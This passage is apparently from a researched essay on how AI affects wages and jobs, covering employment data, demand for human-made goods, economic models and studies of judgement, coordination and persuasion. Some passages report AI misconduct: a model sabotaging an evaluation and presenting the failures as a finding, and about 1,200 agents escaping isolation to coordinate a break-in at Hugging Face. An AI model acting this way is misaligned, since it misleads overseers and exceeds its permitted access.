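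Australia looks better for young people. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *The AI and employment in Australia report*, the government's first study of the subject, finds no broad upheaval, but slower growth in occupations more exposed to automation than in others. The study uses quarterly figures for 355 occupations, according to The Daily Aus' *Women, uni grads' jobs at highest risk of AI automation*. Some routine office jobs were already declining before ChatGPT.

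CCIWA's *AI yet to disrupt jobs but exposed occupations soften* reports that employment of Australians aged 20 to 24 has grown slightly faster than that of older workers since November 2022, and that unemployment among graduates of that age was 5.4% in February 2026. In the American ADP data, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 2% while employment of every older group grew. The Australian employment figure covers all occupations, so employment of young people in the exposed ones could still have fallen. But AI is available in both countries, so the difference suggests that American conditions explain part of the decline there. American firms have hired and dismissed fewer people since 2022, and a general slowdown in hiring hurts people who do not yet have a job.

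### What clients ask for on Upwork

The most recent evidence on demand comes from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (November 2026), by three researchers at OpenAI and three at Upwork. Both companies have a stake in the findings. The researchers sorted more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations into Upwork's categories of work and compared them with the jobs clients post on the site.

Content writing makes up 14.5% of ChatGPT conversations and 1.3% of Upwork job posts in the first half of 2026. Between early 2023 and early 2025, posts for content writing fell at more than twice the rate of posts overall. Video and animation work is less common in ChatGPT conversations, and Upwork posts for it grew by about a third relative to the rest of the site.

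Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit the idea that people stop paying for what ChatGPT can do. These were either relatively common in ChatGPT use and lost share on Upwork, or relatively uncommon and gained share. If ChatGPT use and demand on Upwork were unrelated, roughly half of the categories would fit by chance. Six categories were common in ChatGPT use and still gained share, which may mean that AI complements freelancers in those categories.

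The study also reports that fixed-price budgets are about 52% higher for AI-related jobs than for other jobs of the same type posted in the same month. AI-related jobs ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Clients budget more for these projects, but freelancers may not earn more per hour, because the projects may be larger and an advertised budget may differ from what the client pays.

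The two sets of data do not follow the same people, so nobody can tell whether a client who stopped posting writing jobs had turned to ChatGPT. The total number of posts also fell between early 2023 and early 2025, so a category could gain share even as its own number of posts fell. Siddiq and Zhang found separately that Upwork clients rely less on evidence of skill in work exposed to AI. Together, the two studies suggest that demand for some kinds of freelance mental work has weakened, but that clients will still pay people to turn AI's output into a finished product.

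### The size of the repricing

On the central estimate, the extra pay from a year of schooling in the American occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 7% since ChatGPT came out. Over a similar period, the lowest price of reaching a given test score with AI fell by a factor of about 13 each year. Four extra years of schooling still raise pay in the most exposed occupations by about 32%, but would now add almost nothing if the price of human thinking had fallen as fast as that of machine thinking. Each year of schooling also still raises pay there about four times as much as in the least exposed occupations.

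In Denmark, any average effect of chatbots on users' earnings up to the end of 2024 was smaller than 2%. The American estimate could be too large, because it depends heavily on the pay of top earners and on the choice of exposure index. Neither result supports the claim that thinking has lost its value, although both are compatible with the start of a decline.

The fall in hiring is larger than the fall in pay, but it affects a smaller group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and adjusting for education halves the gap that opened between the most and least exposed of them. Wage data also omit part of their loss, because a graduate who never gets a first job as an analyst has no analyst's salary to record. If AI is responsible, it has so far harmed educated workers mainly by making it harder to start a career in which thinking still pays well.

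## Demand for work because a person does it

Buyers value some goods, called human-intrinsic goods, partly because a person provides them. The buyers discussed so far wanted only a result and did not mind whether a person or a machine produced it. A concert audience, however, pays to watch people play, and a machine performance of the same notes would be a different product. If people want enough human-intrinsic goods, human work could keep its value even after machines can do everything else.

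Alex Imas, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the model of coders and writers, argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that people will pay for work because a person does it. He compares AI with the mechanisation of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Machines made food cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and they spent the savings on other things, which created other jobs. He expects AI to do the same to every product whose maker the customer doesn't see. As these commodities get cheaper, Imas thinks people will become richer in real terms and spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and crafts.

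His opening example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop. But the chief executive credited ceramic cups and better seats as well as handwritten notes on cups, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the baristas.

Imas claims that the relational sector will take a growing share of spending in rich countries, and that this will stop labour's share of income from falling to zero. He accepts that labour's share may still fall, and that land, energy and compute may take a lot of income too. He is more worried about poorer countries that make commodities for export, since AI could take their customers before they get rich.

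He also offers this as an answer to the Citrini scenario, in which demand collapses. Owners of capital who already have all the machine-made goods they want could keep buying human attention. That would keep money circulating, but if most of the gains from AI go to these owners, the pay of everyone in the relational sector depends on what the owners choose to buy.

### Where richer people spend their money

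Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for something grows when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. If it is above 1, the good is a luxury, and people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Imas relies on Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, who studied how 39 countries moved from farming to manufacturing and services after the Second World War. A simplified version of their model is

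spending on services ÷ spending on goods = constant × (relative price of services)^(1 − σ) × (real income)^g,

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two, and g is positive if services are more of a luxury than goods.

To apply this to Imas's argument, suppose people spend £1 on human services for every £9 on machine-made goods. AI then makes them four times as rich and makes human services four times as expensive relative to goods. If σ is 0.5, the price change doubles relative spending on human services. If g is 1.5, the higher income multiplies it by a further eight. People now spend £16 on human services for every £9 on goods, which raises the human share of spending from 10% to 64%. Income accounts for three of the four doublings in relative spending, and Baumol's cost disease accounts for the other. The numbers are invented, but the split is roughly the one Imas describes.

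Imas writes that income effects account for over 75% of structural change. This figure comes from a 2019 draft by Comin and colleagues, who lowered it to 73% in their 2020 revision. Both figures are shares of the movement of jobs that the model predicts, which differs slightly from the actual movement. An earlier study of American data by Timo Boppart found that income and prices mattered about equally.

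What people buy with the extra income matters more than the exact percentage. "Services" covers banking and telecommunications as well as nursing, so the historical shift towards services doesn't show that people prefer services from a human. Richer people could just as well buy more services from machines.

Household data offer slightly better evidence of demand for human work. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend relatively more on things that take a lot of labour to produce. But a restaurant meal takes a lot of labour partly because nobody yet sells a machine that can cook and serve it well. Some diners may want a human waiter, while others would be happy with a robot. Data on past spending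 cannot distinguish between these groups as long as machines can't do the job.

### Paying for what others cannot have

Imas therefore needs evidence that people care who made a product, and he looks for it in experiments on exclusivity. Following the literary scholar René Girard, he argues that we want things partly because other people want them and can't have them. This desire depends on comparison, so getting richer does not satisfy it.

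In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) tested the idea with goods that participants could not easily buy elsewhere. In the first experiment, 118 people said how much they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to decide who would lose the chance to buy one. The median offer was $5 among those who still had the chance, compared with $2.50 in sessions where nobody was excluded. Imas's statement that willingness to pay roughly doubled is based on these medians, while the average offer rose by nearly 50%.

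Imas also mentions an experiment on demand curves in which the median bid nearly doubled again. In the published version, 100 people bid for a print of a painting, and the median bid rose from $4 to $6 when they knew that 40 of them would not be allowed to buy it. The median nearly doubled, from $5 to $9, only among the 53% who bid more because of the exclusion. Another 22% bid less.

A further experiment with 446 people supports Imas's explanation of these results. When participants knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, raising the number who might miss out from one to three added $0.68 to the average bid of $3.67. When they knew that the others wanted it less, the same increase made no detectable difference, so people were not just reacting to scarcity.

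But a company can make a product exclusive without employing anybody to make it by hand. Imas and Madarász give the example of OnePlus, which let only a random selection of interested customers buy its new phone. A newer experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints, links exclusivity to human work. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but only 21% to the value of an AI-generated one. Imas thinks this is because people see AI's work as always reproducible by anyone. He gives no sample size or margin of error in the essay, so it is hard to know how reliable the difference is.

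Exclusivity is also a poor basis for mass employment, because it requires some people to go without. It can support a market for unique prints or a tailor with a long waiting list, but it doesn't explain why a whole population would want more nurses and teachers. Imas includes these jobs because the worker's warmth, memory and attention are part of the service. That is plausible, but wanting those qualities is a different motive from wanting something exclusive, and none of these experiments tested it.

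### How a mild preference could dominate spending

In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that a taste for human work could in theory strongly support labour's share of income, but argues that it probably won't be enough to maintain that share. He thinks wages may well rise even if the share falls, though he does not rule out wages falling to zero.

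In his first model, people get satisfaction, u, from machine-made goods, K, and human work, L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work only 1, so the preference for human work is mild. More of either adds less and less. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to the satisfaction from one more unit, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human work. Labour's share of spending is therefore

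L × e^(−L) ÷ (L × e^(−L) + 10K × e^(−K)).

Machines can multiply, but the number of workers per person cannot, so the table keeps L at 1.

| Machine-made goods (K) | Price of one unit of human work, in machine-made goods | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

At K = 10, people have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them. Human work then provides only 6% of their satisfaction but accounts for 99% of their spending, because prices depend on how much people value one more unit, not on the total satisfaction a good provides.

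Human work is also a luxury in this model. When K is 5, anyone with less than 38% of the average budget buys only machine-made goods. A person with an average budget spends about half of it on human work, and a very rich person about five sixths.

Labour's share tends to zero in Restrepo's model because enough compute can replace any kind of work, whereas here no amount of compute can replace L. Trammell thinks economists overlook this possibility because they usually lump everything an economy makes into a single "output". In such a model, labour can remain essential only if it is also essential for making more machines, which seems unlikely. But machines could build other machines without help while people still wanted human singers.

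### Why machine-made goods may keep their share

The share in the table approaches 100% on the assumptions that the supply of everything else can multiply and that people eventually have enough of it. Trammell doubts both.

Other things besides human work are in limited supply. Machines can't produce more natural beaches or historical artefacts, and patents restrict the supply of many other products. If people valued each of ten such goods as much as they value human work in the model, labour would get at most one eleventh of spending, or 9%. Natural resources already earn more than performers do. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.

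Contests can also absorb any amount of machine work. If two companies in a lawsuit both double their AI legal research, neither gains an advantage, but it would be risky for either to stop. When people care only about their share of the total, doubling the supply halves the price, so total spending on the contest stays the same. Such a contest would keep labour's share below 100% but would not push it to zero. A war could push it to zero. If the bigger force is almost certain to win, an extra weapon may be as valuable as the one before it, no matter how many there already are, and military spending can outgrow everything else.

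Some people may also always want more capital. Trammell imagines a utilitarian who can use capital to create happy artificial minds, and who values each unit spent this way as much as α units of her own satisfaction. An extra unit of capital is therefore always worth at least α to her. If everyone were like her and α were 0.01, labour's share would be 79% at K = 10, but 27% at K = 100 and 0.4% at K = 10,000. Even one such person could have a large effect by accumulating enough capital. People who want to live much longer might be just as hard to satisfy.

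Competition for status may not help workers either. Some of the rich will compete by hiring people, but others will compete by owning impressive companies or by being the richest. Those who invest instead of spending will end up with more of the wealth, so their tastes will have more influence on demand over time.

### New things to buy

Trammell's most important objection is that inventors keep adding to the list of things people can buy. He suggests that an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people still spend almost none of that money on singers, because they now buy things like cars and phones.

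He finds the same pattern in soft drinks. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of the American soda market in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. The company could limit supply to the most profitable level, and the drink has a strong identity, but rivals introduced drinks that were close enough for many customers.

A change to the model shows how much this matters:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

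N is the range and quality of things that machines can make. If N stays at 10, labour's share rises to 99% by the time K reaches 100, as in the first model, but if N grows in step with K, labour's share at K = 100 is 1%. The preference for human work is the same in both cases, so the difference depends entirely on whether the range and quality of machine-made things keep growing.

This weakens Imas's argument from present-day spending. Imas treats billionaires' purchases of handmade clothes and art as a guide to what other people will buy when they are richer. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replies that the rich have probably bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, yet we still spend almost nothing on human performers. Similarly, Hubmer finds that richer American households buy more labour-intensive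 goods at any given time, but labour's share of income has fallen as the country has become richer, because technology has created new uses for capital.

Imas answers that factories displaced artisans when most people could barely afford the basic product, and that people will turn back to human-made goods once the basics are cheap enough. But clothes and furniture have been cheap in rich countries for decades, and tailors and cabinetmakers have not returned in large numbers. However, Imas is asking which kinds of work will grow as AI spreads, while Trammell is asking what happens in the very long run. The relational sector could grow for decades before new machine-made goods overtook it.

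### When people have no time for human work

Even free human services might find no customers if machines offered something better to do. Trammell's second utility function allows for the fact that people have only so much time:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L.

L is now the share of time people spend on something human-intrinsic, such as a live play, and N is the quality of what machines offer. People get a satisfaction of 1 if they spend all their time on human-intrinsic experiences, and N(1 − e^(−K)) if they spend it all on machine-made ones. Whenever the second value is above 1, their best choice is L = 0, and demand for human work disappears.

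If N is 2, for example, people spend all their time on human-intrinsic experiences until K reaches 0.69, and none after that. If N is 0.9, they never switch, however many machines there are. In this model, cheap and plentiful machine entertainment eliminates demand for human-intrinsic experiences only if it is also better by enough to outweigh people's preference for a human. Trammell compares human services to slow, bumpy horses, which most travellers would not go back to even if rides were free.

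The switch is abrupt because the model assumes that people never get bored. Suppose instead that each extra hour on either kind of experience adds less than the last, so that u = M√(1 − L) + √L, where M = N(1 − e^(−K)). Demand for human-intrinsic experiences then shrinks as machines improve but never reaches zero. People spend half their time on them when M is 1, 10% when M is 3 and 1% when M is 10.

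Consumers' limited time also restricts demand for some kinds of human work much more than others. An evening at the opera takes three hours of a spectator's time but hundreds of hours of other people's work, and a handmade coat takes no longer to wear than a factory-made one. Busy rich people could therefore still employ many others. Trammell would reply that wardrobe space, appetite and stamina are limited too, much as time is.

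He thinks some human performances may keep their appeal. People already spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch programs, though the programs play better, and it is hard to imagine robots replacing people in football. But if a few stars earn most of the money, labour's share of income could stay steady while typical wages shrink as a share of the economy.

### Restrepo's therapist

Restrepo questions whether people will insist on the human touch. They might not insist on a human therapist if an AI system worked as well as the best therapists in the world, knew them perfectly, never got tired and was available at any time. Nor might they keep a sick child away from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. If they would accept AI in such cases, the human touch makes people more expensive to replace but not irreplaceable, as Restrepo's model assumes. People may still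 do the work in hospitality and live entertainment, but the cost of compute would cap their pay.

The example of the child is convincing because parents want a cure and will accept it from anyone. Therapy is less clear because some patients want to be rid of their anxiety and others want somebody to understand them. A machine could satisfy the first group by getting results, but perhaps not the second, even if it said exactly what a good therapist would say. A football match offers nothing beyond the players' own performance that a machine could deliver instead.

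Restrepo's argument is therefore strongest for services that people buy mainly for their results. This is a difficulty for Imas, whose hopes for employment depend more on care and education than on concerts. People go to doctors to get well and to teachers to learn. A patient may value a nurse's kindness and still choose the hospital with the better survival rate.

### Experiments with human and AI labels

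Most experiments on whether people prefer human work concern art. Researchers typically show everyone the same work and tell some of them that a machine made it. Because the work is identical, any difference in ratings must come from what people believe about its maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises many such studies. People like a painting less when they think AI made it, and they rate it as less beautiful, less profound and worth less. Similar effects occur for music and for the credibility of news headlines.

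People can also keep preferring human work after experiencing the machine version. In one of these studies, people rated an image without knowing who made it, then rated it lower after learning that AI had made it. In another, people rated AI images lower even though they said they couldn't tell them from human ones. The usual explanations are that people value the effort behind a work, its connection to a maker, and the feelings and intentions they attribute to a human mind. Better AI will not necessarily weaken any of these reasons.

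*Struggle Premium* (2026) cites evidence that people raise their rating of human art rather than lower their rating of AI art. If so, the preference is more than suspicion of a new technology and may be less likely to fade as AI becomes familiar. In the paper's own survey, 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. A study reported in ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) also found that consumers value art by people more highly.

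People who say they would pay more for human work may not do so, however. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people part of a short story, labelled as written by either a human or AI, and offered them the chance to pay or work to read the rest. Readers rated the story lower when they thought AI had written it, but they gave up about as much money and time to finish it. In Imas and Mandel's experiment, by contrast, people bid differently for human and AI prints, possibly because a print is something to own, perhaps exclusively, while the readers mainly wanted to know how the story ended.

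These experiments expose people only briefly to pictures, music and text. They can't show whether pupils would return to a human tutor, or patients to a human therapist, after months with a machine that did the job well, which is the kind of choice Restrepo's argument concerns. Art is also a favourable case for human work, because buyers often care who the artist is, while few people ask who designed their physiotherapy exercises.

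### Proving that a person did it

A human premium is of little use to workers if buyers can't tell who did the work. According to *Unlimited Editions* (2025), people identify AI-generated art only slightly better than chance. Their guesses also seem to favour machines. When people love AI-generated art, "they think a human made it", according to the subtitle of *Beauty Is Human*.

The prints from Imas and Mandel's experiment illustrate what human makers lose without reliable labels. With such labels, the only copy of a human-made print is worth $14.40 and the only copy of an AI print $12.10. Without them, a buyer who thinks there is an even chance that a person made the print will pay at most $13.25. If nine prints in ten come from AI, the buyer will pay only $12.33, and the human artist's premium shrinks from $2.30 to $0.23. Artists who can't cover their costs at that price will leave the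 market, which makes the remaining prints even less likely to be human-made. Cover letters lost value to employers in a similar way once AI could write them.

Visible flaws are unlikely to solve the problem, since AI can easily imitate them. *Struggle Premium* cites research by Yusa and colleagues in which drawing attention to the human labour in AI-assisted art made it seem more authentic than imperfections did. A video of the artist at work may therefore help, but only while such videos are hard to fake. Otherwise, buyers need someone they trust to check. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation, and the position paper on human-provenance verification mentioned at the start treats such checks as part of the infrastructure that labour markets will need. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than the premium it protects, so a $3 certificate would be useless for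 a print with a $2.30 premium.

Work done in person needs much less proof that a human did it. A hairdresser's customer can see who is cutting the hair, and a concert audience can see who is on stage. If work valued for being done by a person has any advantage, that advantage should last longest in services where provider and customer meet. Illustrators, writers and online tutors are in a weaker position, even if their customers care just as much about dealing with a human.

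However, a person's presence does not prove that they did all the work themselves. A therapist can ask an AI system for advice between sessions, and a teacher can deliver a lesson that a model wrote. Some customers may not mind, since *Unlimited Editions* reports that viewers generally respond better to art that people and machines make together than to fully automated art. In jobs like therapy and teaching, customers would pay for human company and attention while machines did more of the thinking.

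## Judgement, verification, persuasion and coordination as human niches

Some human work may keep its price because people still do it better than machines, whether or not customers care who does it. The usual candidates are checking what machines produce, judging what is worth doing, managing groups and persuading people. This advantage lasts only until machines catch up, and AI already has in some of these areas.

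### Measurement and verification

According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, whether machines can take over a task now depends on whether anyone can measure the result, rather than on how routine the task is. AI can learn to do better at any task that can be scored, however long people have to train for it. Pay for measurable work therefore falls towards the cost of compute, and high pay is concentrated in work whose outcomes are hard to measure. Tax returns, for example, are difficult to prepare but easy to score, because they can be checked against rules. It is hard to score a decision to enter a new market, because the results take years to arrive and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

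The paper sorts work into four kinds by comparing the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of verifying the result.

| | People can afford to check the result | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone": machines do the work and people check it | "Runaway Risk Zone": machines can do the work, but nobody knows how well |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone": people do the work and buyers can see its quality | "Pure Tacit Zone": people do the work and buyers have to trust them |

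Automation gets cheaper as compute gets cheaper, but checking the output takes human time. The paper therefore predicts that a growing amount of work will be cheap to automate but too expensive to check, which will make reliable checkers scarce. It notes that in the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, a person could judge the result in seconds.

AI's output still needs checking. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had found. The models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, and their best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The article's subtitle warns that AI "will claim otherwise".

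A new measurement can eliminate the extra pay a skill earns because it is hard to measure. Suppose a hospital pays extra for nurses who can sense which patients are about to get worse. If monitors then record every patient continuously, and software links the readings to what happened next, the hospital can use the results to train a machine to make the same predictions. The nurses are as perceptive as before, but the hospital no longer needs to pay extra for their skill. The paper argues that AI speeds this up because it can turn sounds, images and conversations into data.

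Experts may speed it up too. Each can gain by turning their experience into training data, even though the data help to train a replacement. The paper calls this the "Codifier's Curse". The customer-support assistant that learned from successful agents' conversations is an early example of know-how moving from workers to a firm's software.

Human checkers would also lose their advantage if machines could check each other. The paper warns that machine checking creates false confidence, since similar models tend to miss the same mistakes. But a program can check a formal proof, and automatic tests can catch many faults in software. The assumption that checking is limited by human time is therefore much safer for business strategy than for mathematics.

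### Legal responsibility

The law can keep people in work even where machines are just as good. If only a doctor may sign off a scan, a hospital needs a doctor, however accurate its software is. Radiologists' pay is at a record high, which shows how valuable this protection can be. But those who make the rule can change it, and better training will not protect workers if they do.

Liability rules also affect how much firms will pay for checking. Suppose a firm earns £100 for reviewing a contract. AI can do the review for £1, but one review in ten contains a mistake that costs £2,000. A person charges £50 to check the review and will catch any mistake. The table shows the firm's average profit per contract.

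| | Firm pays for the whole loss | Firm pays for a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI review, unchecked | −£101 | £79 |
| AI review, checked by a person | £49 | £49 |

A firm that has to cover the whole loss will pay up to £99 for each check, so it hires the checker. If it has to cover only a tenth, it will pay no more than £20, so it skips the check and its clients bear most of the loss. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends laws that make firms bear such losses. Demand for human checkers therefore depends partly on what lawmakers decide.

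The paper also predicts that people willing to take responsibility for machines' work will be highly paid, and that companies will sell guarantees of that work as a service. But somebody with £50,000 in savings can't credibly guarantee a £10 million project. Companies and insurers can, so much of the reward for bearing the risk is likely to go to owners of capital. An employee's signature is valuable mainly when the law limits who may sign.

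Even then, the law may protect few jobs. Suppose ten surveyors each write 200 reports a year. If software drafts the reports and checking one takes a tenth as long as writing it, a single surveyor can sign all 2,000. The other nine keep their jobs only if people order many more reports or a rule limits how many each surveyor may sign. Radiologists' record pay suggests that they have not lost jobs this way so far.

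### Judgement

Gilman (2026), in *How To Future-Proof Your Career In The Age Of AI*, argues that the most valuable workers will be those who can find what matters in large amounts of AI output and get others to act on it. Employers find this kind of judgement hard to measure, so it should be relatively safe if the theory of measurability is right.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards that apply to staff, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if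 a person had submitted it.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the output length of the other models it was testing that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

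Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none of the six met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models recycled known ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another reason to doubt that AI can replace human checkers yet. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

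A score of 82% may overstate how close AI is to doing the job, because the missing items may be the hardest. The test also leaves out some of AI's successes. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, at one small research organisation.

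People also do better than models on tests of research judgement, though by varying amounts. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed.

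*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) finds that the newest models can design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. It also mentions broader analyses in which AI's ability to direct its own experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

Judgement may therefore be a short-lived niche. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The share of projects on which the best AI agent at least matched the professional rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16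 percent of freelance jobs*. People still did better on most projects, but few workers could adapt their careers to a change of that size in eight months.

The tests themselves may help close the gap. A list of requirements for a good research article, or a set of paired proposals with experts' verdicts, turns part of what people call judgement into a score that developers can train models to improve.

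### Coordination

People may also stay valuable because they can get others to work together. Imas and colleagues examine this in their model of coders, writers and coordinators, which treats skill at a task and skill at coordination as separate abilities. Task skill raises what each worker produces. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits of dividing up the work. In their example,

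best firm size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1.

A firm with an average coordination score of 0.75 works best with 6 workers, and one with a score of 0.97 with about 57. There is no best size at a score of 1 or above, because every extra worker makes the others more productive.

The model has a large market, where buyers take any quantity at the going price, and a small one, where they want at most 200 units. The table shows how pay changes as AI gets better at tasks while its coordination ability stays at the human average. The specialists in the table are the coders and writers.

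| AI's task skills | Specialists' pay | Coordinators' pay |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| Average for a person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than any person's | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Coordinators start out earning much less than specialists but end up earning more, because their pay falls by 80% while the specialists' pay falls by 91%. The coordinators work alongside AI copies in the large market, where each coordinator makes many capable copies more productive. The specialists move to the small market.

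If AI also becomes better than people at coordination and its score passes 1, one giant AI firm takes over the large market and human coordinators lose their jobs. Specialists keep working in the small market, because the giant firm's costs are low only if it can sell enormous quantities. Coordination, the ability that served people best while AI was bad at it, is therefore the first to become worthless.

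The small market protects specialists only if their alternative to working is poor. Not working is worth 0.25 to them, so they accept 0.39. Imas and colleagues also try a version in which not working is worth 1. As AI's coordination score rises, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until it reaches about 0.85, and then all lose them at once, because AI-only firms have become cheaper than human ones and the specialists will not work for less. Steady employment is therefore not enough to show that a niche is safe. When AI instead improves gradually at tasks inside a mixed firm, the firm sheds specialists a few at a time.

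Imas and colleagues believe today's AI still coordinates poorly. They cite a 2025 study in which teams of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and another in which adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. The systems in those studies are now old, but as recently as September 2026, Noam Brown of OpenAI attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents, and the rest to what single agents can do when they work for a long time.

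During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a shared store of software and used it to set up a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination, because the agents shared false beliefs and neglected their assigned tasks. It was a failure from an employer's point of view, but it also suggests that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without a human manager.

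AI may eventually have a structural advantage in coordination. Copies of one model can pass each other everything they are working on, while people have to summarise and often leave something out. Copies can also share one objective, while employees have their own careers to consider. Human managers know how to deal with these problems, but the problems become less common as a firm employs fewer people.

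### Persuasion and social skill

Employers began paying more for social skill well before generative AI, and persuasion is one of its most marketable forms. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other universities tested whether people still have an advantage over AI in persuasion, running four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it.

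The researchers gave the human side plenty of help. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how far each group shifted opinion compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

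| Persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion contest | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI was more persuasive than every human group, and no individual did better than AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. The AI models were weaker than the best now on sale.

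In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence. AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The exact multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but AI's lead of 14.7 pence is well established. People also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. This is some evidence against the idea that compassion will set human workers apart, though people may have rated AI highly because it had convinced them.

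AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When AI had to write short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

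People may still have an advantage in spoken conversation, but this is only a guess because nobody in these experiments spoke aloud. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. At that speaking pace, AI would also need about two minutes to say 294 words. Typing may have especially handicapped the canvassers, who are used to talking to people in person.

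The experiments also involved paid strangers. Salespeople with long-standing clients, negotiators and politicians might do better than the people tested here. Few people outside a study will spend 15 minutes exchanging messages with a machine designed to get money from them. Access to people willing to listen may therefore stay valuable after skill at arguing becomes cheap.

Most of the effect on opinions also fades. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI is thus most likely to replace human persuaders where the customer decides immediately, as with a donation or an online sale. These experiments did not test the ability to keep a client's trust for years, which is a different skill.

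### Where future experts learn

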